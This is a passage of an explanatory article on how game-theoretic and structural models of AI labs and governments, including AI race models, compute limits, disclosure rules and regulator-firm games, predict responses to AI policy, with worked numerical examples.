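# Game-theoretic and structural models of AI developers and governments as tools for predicting how they respond to policy

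## Why fixed goals might predict what past behaviour cannot

Game-theoretic and structural models of AI policy are mathematical models that treat AI companies and governments as decision makers with goals, and derive from those goals what each would do under given rules. Economists developed the method to forecast how households and firms respond to taxes and monetary policy. Researchers now apply it to questions such as whether a company would test its systems for longer under a safety law, or whether a country that can no longer buy advanced chips would build its own. Many of these models represent a company or state, with all its factions and departments, as a unitary actor, meaning one decision maker with one set of goals.

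The main alternative to a structural model is a reduced-form forecast, which extends patterns in observed behaviour without modelling the goals behind them. If AI companies have for years tested new systems for about nine weeks before release, the reduced-form forecast for the next test is also about nine weeks. A structural model derives the nine weeks from what the company wants, what it believes and what limits it faces, so the modeller can solve it again under a rule that nobody has tried. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) ranks policy questions by difficulty. Judging a policy that has already run is the easiest, carrying the result over to a new setting is harder, and the hardest is forecasting the effects of a policy with no precedent, as much of AI policy requires.

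### The Lucas critique

The best-known argument against relying on past patterns is the Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) reduces it to a syllogism. The equations in a forecasting model summarise how people behave, and people do what serves them best in the circumstances they expect. A new policy changes those circumstances, so it also changes people's behaviour and, with it, the equations the forecaster meant to use.

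Lucas was attacking the large models of the US economy that economists then used to advise governments. Simulations with those models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that this trade-off appeared in the data only because inflation sometimes took people by surprise. Sellers mistook part of a general rise in prices for a better price for their own goods, and produced more. Once a government made higher inflation its policy, people would come to expect it and the extra output would disappear.

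Lucas worked out how large the error could be in one case. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how far a tax credit raises companies' spending on equipment, assuming that companies take any credit to be permanent. But governments often intend such credits as a temporary stimulus, and a company that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy equipment earlier than it otherwise would. Lucas calculated that this difference in expectations would give a credit that lasts a year on average, with gaps of about five years, roughly 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit of the same size, though he thought a better treatment of delays would lower that figure somewhat. For a credit that came often and never lasted, the ratio was about 7.

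Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors, so slow drift never caused large errors. These corrections improve the forecast for the next quarter but give no information about the effect of a different policy. Similarly, having predicted the last five AI releases to the week does not qualify someone to say how a licensing law would affect the sixth.

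### The parts of a structural model

An objective, or payoff function, is a formula for what the modeller assumes an actor maximises. For an AI company, it might be revenue minus the expected cost of accidents. A constraint is a limit on the actor's choices, such as the number of chips a company can buy. Beliefs are the actor's expectations about things it cannot observe, such as how close a rival is to release. A best response is the choice that best serves an actor's objective, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every actor is playing a best response. For example, two labs that both release in March are in equilibrium if neither would do better by changing its date while the other keeps to March.

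The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A lab has finished training a system and must choose how many weeks, t, to test it before release. Testing is worth 12√t to the lab in avoided risk. The square root makes early weeks worth more than late ones, as they would be if the first tests caught the commonest faults. Each week also costs the lab 2 in ground lost to rivals. The lab's objective is therefore

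12√t − 2t

and the lab does best to stop at the point where a little more testing adds exactly as much as it costs. The added value per week at t is 6/√t, which equals 2 when t = 9. Counted in whole weeks, the ninth adds about 2.06 and the tenth would add about 1.95, less than its cost.

Now a government passes a rule that slows the rivals too, so a week of delay costs the lab only 1. Because the lab has always tested for nine weeks, a trend forecast predicts nine weeks again. The structural model predicts 36 weeks, the solution to 6/√t = 1. In general, the model predicts (a/(2c))² weeks of testing, where a is the value the lab puts on testing (here 12) and c is the weekly cost of delay, so halving the cost quadruples the testing time.

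A lab's beliefs about its rivals affect c, the weekly cost it expects. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will evade the rule, it expects a weekly cost of 1.5 and tests for 16 weeks.

So far the model has taken the rivals' conduct as given. Suppose instead that two identical labs each choose how long to test, and that each week of delay lowers a lab's score on its own objective by 2 if its rival tests for nine weeks but by 1 if its rival tests for 36. Nine weeks is then the best response to nine, and 36 is the best response to 36. Both outcomes are equilibria, with the same goals and no new law, a situation economists call multiple equilibria. Each lab would score 36 in the slow equilibrium and 18 in the fast one, yet a lab in the fast one gains nothing by slowing down alone. Here a forecaster who knew the labs' goals perfectly still could not tell from them which outcome to expect.

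A rule can also change the goal. Managers who used to ask how much risk remained may, once a legal minimum exists, ask only whether they have met it. Suppose the lab comes to treat the minimum as enough, and the 12 falls to 6. With the weekly cost at 1, the lab now stops where 3/√t equals 1, which is again at nine weeks. An observer who saw nine weeks of testing both before and after the rule could easily conclude that it had done nothing, when it had halved both the cost of testing and how much the lab values it. The trend forecast is right, but only because these two changes cancel out.

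### What has to stay fixed

The prediction of 36 weeks depends on the 12 staying the same. The assumption that an actor's objective stays the same when policy changes is called invariance. The idea is older than the Lucas critique, and Lucas acknowledged the economist Jacob Marschak, among others, as a forerunner.

Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits Marschak's 1953 essay with the clearest statement of why a planner would need a structural model. If a policy has been in force before, a forecaster who can adjust for whatever else has changed only needs to look up what happened. Marschak considered a tax on a good that had never been taxed, where the only records show how buyers and sellers responded when the price moved for other reasons. A tax at rate τ makes buyers pay (1 + τ) times what sellers receive, which to a buyer is a price rise like any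 other. The forecaster can therefore put this difference between the two prices into the supply and demand equations and solve for the new price and quantity.

Heckman stresses that this approach works only if the forecaster both knows the equations and can link the new policy to something that has varied in the past. A tax on computing power plausibly has such a link, because labs have had to respond to changes in the price of chips. A law that let a regulator forbid a training run would have a much weaker link.

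Marschak also saw that a forecaster can often manage without knowing the full structure, a principle that Heckman later named Marschak's Maxim. In the testing example, a forecaster who observes nine weeks of testing can infer only that a is six times c, which fits 12 and 2 but also 24 and 4. That ratio is enough to predict the effect of a rule that halves the weekly cost, since both pairs then give 36 weeks. For a rule that takes 1 off the weekly cost, the forecaster needs the actual values of a and c, because the first pair gives 36 weeks and the second gives 16.

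In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz defined a relationship as structural with respect to a class of interventions if those interventions leave it unchanged. As Heckman (2023) points out in *Econometric Causality*, that class need not include every intervention. The lab's 12 may be structural for a rule that slows rivals but not for one that sets a legal minimum. The modeller therefore has to argue separately for each policy that a model of AI companies is structural.

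Economists have found real cases in which people's objectives changed. John Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, gives the example of welfare stigma. Only 69 percent of the US families eligible for one welfare programme took part, and economists explained why the rest did not by adding stigma, a dislike of claiming, to the families' objective. But governments can influence stigma. The Reagan administration suggested that many people on disability benefits were impostors and audited recipients in large numbers, after which new applications fell dramatically. Rust's own models could reproduce the full fall only if stigma had risen. A forecaster who had measured stigma beforehand and held it fixed would have predicted too small a response. Rust warned that structural modellers who cannot defend the assumption that policy leaves their parameters unchanged are open to a second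 Lucas critique, this time of their own models.

### Sims's objection

The economist Christopher Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, observed that academic macroeconomists had come to regard the older forecasting methods as discredited, then defended a version of them and called the critique "a cautionary footnote". Brainard and Perry (1982), in their *Editors' Summary* of the journal issue, report that Sims accepted the critique in principle but thought it had little reach. He argued that most policy choices are ordinary moves by officials whose habits the public already knows, rather than changes of regime, meaning lasting switches from one rule of conduct to another. When a government does announce a new regime, people have reason to doubt it, because policy comes out of bargaining among many officials and because a government that gained by announcing a rule may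 later gain by dropping it. Beliefs therefore shift slowly, and so do the patterns that forecasters rely on.

Sims proposed treating a policy change as another disturbance to a system of historical patterns, and judging official forecasts by how many unusual disturbances would have to occur for them to come true. By this method, the Reagan administration's projections for 1982 to 1984 required output to repeatedly exceed what historical patterns predicted.

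Lucas had already answered part of this by pointing out that some policies change behaviour at once. When a government announces that an income tax surcharge is temporary, people go on spending much as before, so a forecast of lower spending based on past patterns fails immediately. He added that slow changes in behaviour are still effects of the policy, and that an adviser who looks only a few quarters ahead leaves them out.

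Leeper and Zha (2003) gave a fuller reply in *Modest policy interventions*, which asks how large a policy move must be before the critique matters. In their model, the central bank switches at random between regimes of low and high money growth. The public sees the money growth but not the regime, and revises its guess about the regime as new figures arrive. A policy move has a direct effect, which past patterns capture. If the move persuades people that the regime has changed, it also has a further effect, which past patterns miss. Leeper and Zha call a move modest if its direct effect stays well within two standard deviations of what the current regime normally produces. They found that many of the moves the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that a model of past patterns can forecast their effects reliably. They also found that a small, lasting change is more likely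 to make such a forecast wrong than a large, brief one.

The history of US inflation gives Sims some support. Sims and Zha estimated in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?* that the differences between monetary regimes were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s.

Fewer changes in AI policy are modest. A small revision to an existing chip export threshold may be similar enough to earlier revisions that past responses are a fair guide. But a first licensing law for advanced AI would be a change of regime, with no long record of ordinary variation to compare it with. Sims's doubts about announcements still apply, but here they weaken a careless structural forecast as much as they weaken the critique. The lab that half believes in the rule tests for 16 weeks, while a modeller who assumed full belief would have predicted 36.

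Governments are also actors in many of these models, yet analysts usually treat a new policy as a one-time surprise. Leeper and Zha, following Thomas Cooley and others, call this logically inconsistent because it assumes the public believes the government could never do what it has just done. Herschel Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, proposed modelling the policymaker's choice as well, and distinguished counterfactuals from forecasts. A counterfactual is a claim about what labs would do if a law passed. To forecast what labs will do, analysts must also judge whether a government with its own goals would pass the law and enforce it.

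Even if there is a good argument against extending past patterns, a structural model won't necessarily predict better. In 1999, Heckman judged the record of such models in economics mixed at best, and noted that the data had yielded few stable structural parameters. To predict an AI company or a government with one, researchers need to know whether the assumed goal, such as 12√t − 2t, leaves out something the lab cares about, and whether the goal stays fixed when the policy arrives. They also need to know whether any data they are likely to get could settle either question, since several different goals would lead the lab to choose the same nine weeks.

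## Models of developers racing and underinvesting in safety

In the testing example, the modeller set a fixed amount of ground that the lab lost to rivals with each week of delay. In a race model, where actors gain from finishing first and can go faster by spending less on safety, that loss is calculated within the model. How far a developer falls behind by being cautious depends on how cautious its rivals are, and all of them can end up taking more risk than any of them wants.

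Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. In these models, the losers only miss out on a prize. Models of AI races add a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever causes it, so each developer wants to beat its rivals but also wants them to be safe.

### The first model of an AI race

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in their model starts with some capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

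A team's choice also depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − e. A team with zero enmity therefore values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a version of the model to companies and suggests that their enmity might be low because coming first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy they depend on.

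Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore prefers to cut corners whenever es is greater than Δ, and the safest the leader can afford to be is

s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ/e is more than that. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With half the enmity it can afford safety of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

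Surprisingly, information can make the race in this model more dangerous. If two bitter rivals have capabilities that are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. A small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning, but the lower chance that a win is safe would cancel the gain. A larger cut would leave the team worse off.

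If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice is to set safety at half its capability (s = x/2). Every team except the strongest possible one then cuts safety, and the average risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses full safety when it is ahead by 1 or more, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, its lead limits how safe it can be, and the average risk across all cases rises to 42%.

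These numbers depend on the teams being such bitter rivals. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and falls to 42% when both capabilities are published.

In a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager questioned two assumptions behind the original model's result: that even the slightest lead guarantees winning the race, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Luck also affects who gets to a new technology first, and a loser's unsafe AI can do harm too. The draft became *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024).

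In the 2022 draft, a lead in performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A race's decisiveness is how much a small lead helps, and it is infinite in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. For most parameter values, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Publishing teams' capabilities makes them compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety if they learn they are close. The second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive, so publication usually makes disaster less likely in less decisive races.

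Emery and colleagues also let the overall risk depend on the losers' safety as well as the winner's. The more the losers' safety counts, the riskier the race becomes, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because every team has an incentive to rely on the others' precautions.

### Racing for something worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why a company might stay in a race whose prize is no longer worth having. In the model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival.

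In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once the number of firms reaches a critical market size, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so if others are racing anyway, it may as well join and hope to win.

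An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two identical firms race, a safe win is worth 60 to the winner, and doom costs each firm 100. There is a 40% chance that AGI brings doom. To the firm that gets there first, AGI is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4, so both firms would be better off if nobody built it. Each firm wins half the time, so racing is worth

0.5 × 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −22

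A firm that drops out while its rival carries on at the same risk gets −40. It does better to race.

The expected cost of doom, 40, appears in both of these payoffs, so it cancels out when they are compared. If doom cost 1,000 instead of 100, racing would still be better than dropping out by 18. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on this cancellation and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing.

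That conclusion assumes that a firm's own conduct has no effect on the risk. Suppose instead that when one firm drops out, the other can take more care, and the risk falls to 20%. Dropping out then has a payoff of −20, which is better than −22. The decision now depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −100, a firm drops out only if doing so brings the risk below 22%, but if the payoff is −1,000, the risk only has to fall below about 38%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how large the firms think the catastrophe would be and how much each thinks its own restraint would reduce the risk.

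In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous if the market is above that size. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

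In the model, firms also have a reason to commit to moving more slowly and safely. If one firm's commitment is credible, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private firms.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita uses the model to interpret companies' calls for regulation. Some AI leaders have warned that the technology is dangerous and asked for rules while spending billions of dollars to develop it. He told UChicago Harris that these requests need not be public-spirited, since a rule that binds the whole industry relieves each firm of pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But a public-spirited company would ask for the same rule, so the request alone is not enough to determine a company's goals.

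### When firms can pace each other

In the models so far, each developer chooses once how careful to be. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course, so they can reward restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether this ability is enough to produce pacing, in which developers hold back AI capabilities so that they don't advance faster than safety. They wrote shortly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to pace the frontier.

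Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and its profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit, and a rival's progress lowers it by less, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

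There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment. The rate of disaster (the hazard) may jump when that firm crosses the threshold and may rise as it moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because systems already above the threshold remain a risk until safety catches up.

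Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. Let the discount rate, r, be 0.3 a year and α − β be 0.2, and let safety advance at half of racing speed, so g = 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant h whenever the leader is above the threshold. If both firms pace permanently, they advance at half speed and their profits grow at 0.1 a year without risk. The value of this path, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

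1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

If both race permanently, their profits grow at 0.2 a year for as long as they survive. The hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, and racing is worth

1/(0.3 − 0.2 + h)

With a 5% hazard, permanent racing is worth 6.67, so the firms prefer it to pacing. With a 15% hazard it is worth 4, so they prefer pacing, and at 10% they are indifferent.

At a 5% hazard, racing firms have only a 37% chance of surviving 20 years, and disaster is certain eventually. They still prefer to race because, at a discount rate of 0.3, a dollar earned in 20 years is worth about a quarter of a cent today. More patient firms would give more weight to late disasters, but also to the faster growth that racing brings. When the hazard is constant, these effects cancel, so the 10% break-even point does not depend on the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises as the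 race goes on, pacing becomes more attractive to more patient firms.

Even if both firms prefer joint pacing, it does not follow that they will pace. Each must also want to hold back given what the other is doing. With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's main result divides the possibilities as follows:

| Hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
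| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Each boundary equals the profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. When both firms drop from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α. If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, a leader gains from slowing down at least briefly, even while its rival keeps racing.

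In the worked example, the lower boundary is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, the same as the break-even point. The upper boundary depends on α itself. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the upper boundary is 25%, and a hazard of 15% is compatible with either racing or pacing. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.05, the upper boundary is 12.5%, and the same hazard rules out permanent racing as an equilibrium. Pacing is worth 5 and racing 4 in both cases, so to predict whether firms will pace, a forecaster has to estimate how much each gains at the other's expense as well as how much they gain together.

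In the middle region, firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it paces until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. The same leader would slow down if it expected its rival to pace after catching up.

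Pacing also has to start early enough. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so a leader may prefer to keep racing. The pacing strategy can therefore involve racing from a bad starting point, even in the region where pacing is the only equilibrium.

### How much a disaster matters to the firms

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of the harm to society into account. To see how much this assumption matters in the worked example, suppose each firm also suffers a loss at the moment of disaster worth L times its annual profit at that time. This loss might represent harm to the public or the deaths of the firm's own leaders and their families.

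Pacing carries no risk, so it is still worth 5. At a 5% hazard, racing is now worth

(1 − 0.05L)/0.15

which is 6.67 when L is 0, exactly 5 when L is 5, and 3.33 when L is 10. The firms therefore prefer joint pacing once L exceeds 5. More generally, they prefer it once the hazard exceeds 0.5/(5 + L), so a loss of ten years' profit lowers the break-even hazard from 10% to about 3.3%.

This calculation compares two paths that the firms would follow together and does not prove that either is an equilibrium. A firm may prefer joint pacing to joint racing and still gain by speeding up while its rival holds back. But the calculation does show how sensitive the forecast is to the assumed goal. An analyst who measured the hazard, discount rate and profits perfectly, but wrongly assumed that a company would lose only its profits in a disaster, could conclude that firms want to race when they would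 rather pace together.

### Limits on compute

Computing power, or compute, is one of the easier inputs for a government to tax or restrict. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Each developer maximises

σq − (1 − σ)d − cost of compute

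where q is its chance of winning, σ is the chance that no disaster happens, and d is what a disaster would cost it. The prize for a safe win is 1.

Performance is proportional to Yʷ, where Y is the compute a developer spends on performance and w is how quickly performance grows with that compute. Safety, defined as the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, is proportional to Zᵘ/pᶿ, where Z is the compute spent on safety, u is how quickly safety grows with that compute, and p is performance. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system gets more powerful.

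Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than u/w. This is because a developer that doubles its compute for both purposes multiplies its safety by 2 to the power u − θw, which is less than 1 when θ is greater than u/w. Suppose u and w are both 0.5, and a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1. Doubling its compute lowers those odds to about 7.6 to 1 if θ is 1.5, but raises them to about 10.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5. More expensive compute leads developers to scale down instead, so it reduces the risk of disaster when θ is 1.5 and increases it when θ is 0.5.

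Both this model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imply that a limit on compute can backfire, but for different reasons. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect depends on the technology, specifically whether safety gets harder faster than safety spending can keep up. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it depends on how many firms are competing, because that determines whether they still expect to gain from AGI. So in an industry with few firms but a steep θ, the first model predicts that a limit would help, while the second predicts that the same limit would make AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

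Neither effect includes the benefit of having more time. Jensen and colleagues model the race as a single round of spending, so it has no timeline. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves every year whatever the firms do. A compute cap that lowered the firms' top speed would give the threshold more time to catch up, even if the firms divided their spending as before.

A government can also subsidise a single developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the favoured developer can afford both to win and to be careful. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. When safety and performance conflict sharply, helping the weaker developer narrows the gap between the competitors and leads both to cut corners on safety. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes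 matters worse, but subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious typically helps.

### Fewer developers

A government that wanted a safer race might let developers merge. Whether a model predicts that this would help depends on how it represents an additional competitor. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts more of it toward speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead gives each new lab its own compute. In this model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

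Gan asks how much a month of delay has to reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. The danger is measured as the total hazard over the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If N labs acted as one, they would accept any delay that reduced it by more than the monthly discount rate, r. A lab racing for itself requires a reduction of

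Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ (kappa) is how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger it creates. The second comes from the chance to take the prize from the other N − 1 labs.

With three labs, this is 8.3% a month for a racing lab under Gan's figures, compared with 0.25% for labs acting together. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that the contest is that strong.

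With the same κ, going from two labs to four raises the reduction a lab requires from 5.0% to 10.6% a month and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. Part of these increases comes from assuming that total danger stays the same as labs are added, so each lab accounts for a smaller share of it. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may race less hard once there are more than three, though total risk still rises in all the cases Gan computed.

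*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model by one of the same economists, in which players compete by engaging in an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it exceeds an unknown threshold. Players choose how much of this activity to take on, rather than dividing a pool of resources between speed and safety. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes the group less reckless. A merger that reduced three developers to two would therefore raise the risk in this model, whereas it would lower the risk in Gan's model and in the 2026 model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In all three models, having a single developer would be safest.

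Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early, to gain an advantage from being first, or too late, because each would rather let a rival release first and learn from what happens. The effect of a merger on release timing depends on which motive is stronger.

The models also differ on what rivals do when one developer slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals match a small slowdown only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. This condition always holds with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times each lab's worth with three labs and more than eight times with four. If the prize is smaller than that, rivals speed up.

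Faster safety research makes developers less careful in Gan's model and more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's, because the two models represent safety differently. In Gan's model, safety knowledge makes every level of capability less dangerous, so going fast is less risky. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster than the baseline assumes, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% with labs at their old speed. But racing labs respond by moving more compute into capability research, and the chance falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress sets a limit up to which firms can advance capability without risk. When that limit rises faster, firms give up less growth by staying within it, so they are more willing to do so.

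### Disclosure

Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing developers' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness helps firms to pace. The two results concern different kinds of information, which arrive at different times. In the first model, teams learn how capable they are relative to each other and then make one irreversible choice. Two teams that find they are equally capable cannot agree to be cautious, because neither can see and respond to what the other does next. In the second model, firms see what their rivals are doing as they do it and can start racing if a rival does, and the threat of that response keeps them pacing.

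The threat weakens if firms can hide their progress. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a case in which rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival responds, the firm's lead is too large to close.

Their formula makes it possible to calculate how long a lag the earlier example can tolerate. With a hazard of 15%, α of 0.5 and β of 0.3, pacing is worth 5. Breaking ranks when the lag is T years is worth

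10 − 6 × exp(−0.1T)

With no lag this is 4, the value of open racing, and it reaches 5 when T is about 1.8. Two firms could therefore sustain pacing as long as each saw the other's progress within about 22 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track their internal research. If the hazard is below the lower boundary, however, openness will not make the firms pace, because they prefer to race.

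Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about how to make AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, so the race ends. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each lab bears the full danger of its own work. Labs slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Gan points out that real releases come late, leave out some research and also reach foreign rivals. The argument does not apply to publishing a capability score, because that shares none of the research behind the score.

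A disclosure law could resemble either of the first two models, depending on when companies had to report. If they had to publish their results just before a launch they could no longer postpone, close rivals would learn that they were close too late to coordinate. Regular reports during development would let each company see when a rival was speeding up, and the rival would know that it could be seen.

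## Models in which a regulator sets rules and firms respond

The race models represent a government only as a change in the conditions of the race, such as more expensive chips or one fewer competitor. In other models, a regulator announces a rule, and firms that know the rule then decide how much to spend on safety, what to charge or when to release. Modellers solve these games backwards, working out what the last firm to act would do in every situation it could face, then what the firm before it would do knowing this, and so on back to the rule.

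The regulator in these models has no goals of its own, so the models can be used to estimate what would happen under different rules, but not to forecast which rule a government would choose.

### A safety rule that lowers safety

Many AI products combine the work of a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it to a field such as medicine or law. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) asked which of the two a safety rule should apply to.

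In the model, the developer first chooses how safe and how capable to make the system, and the specialist can then improve both. Revenue depends on the final levels of safety and capability, and the two companies split it in a fixed proportion. Each pays for its own improvements, and either can walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

In the paper's basic example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the companies share equally, and a company that adds x units of safety pays x². The specialist gains 0.5 from each unit and keeps adding safety until the next bit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at x = 0.25. The developer also adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each company's profit from safety is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875. Performance works in the same way but has separate costs, so it doesn't affect these figures.

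Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have safety of at least 0.4, a level it already exceeds. The developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the minimum. Without the rule, the specialist would have added only 0.25, but now it has to add 0.4 or give up the product. The developer gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, without spending anything, which is better than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the specialist's earnings from safety fall from 0.1875 to 0.04.

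Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the basic example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below that range, the developer would earn too little by leaving the work to the specialist. The formulas also imply that a developer with a smaller share of revenue would leave the work to the specialist over a narrower range of requirements, between 0.45 and 0.5 if it received 20% instead of half.

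The result also holds for other numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule on the specialist will backfire if costs are quadratic, as they are here, if both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, and if work on one quality does not make work on the other too much more expensive. In their model, a rule that binds only the developer never backfires.

They also let the companies renegotiate their shares of revenue after learning the rule but before investing. They tried settling the bargain by maximising the sum of the two companies' gains, the product of those gains, or the smaller gain. Some rules backfired under all three methods. A new split changes what each company gains from a unit of safety, but the developer still pays none of the specialist's costs.

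A stronger rule that binds both companies can benefit both. Suppose the developer must reach safety of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1. Each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives revenue of 0.5. Each therefore earns 0.25 from safety, up from 0.1875, and the product becomes twice as safe.

The companies could not reach this outcome by promising each other to do more, because the developer knows that the specialist, which moves last, would add only 0.25 whatever it had promised. The rule is a commitment device that assures each company that the other will do its part. If the regulator instead required safety of 1 from the specialist alone, the product would be just as safe, but the developer would contribute only enough to keep the specialist from walking away, leaving the specialist with no profit.

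These results show that a rule can backfire, but not that any existing rule does. The journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), describes its numerical examples as illustrations, not measurements of current regulation.

### Who bears the cost of compliance

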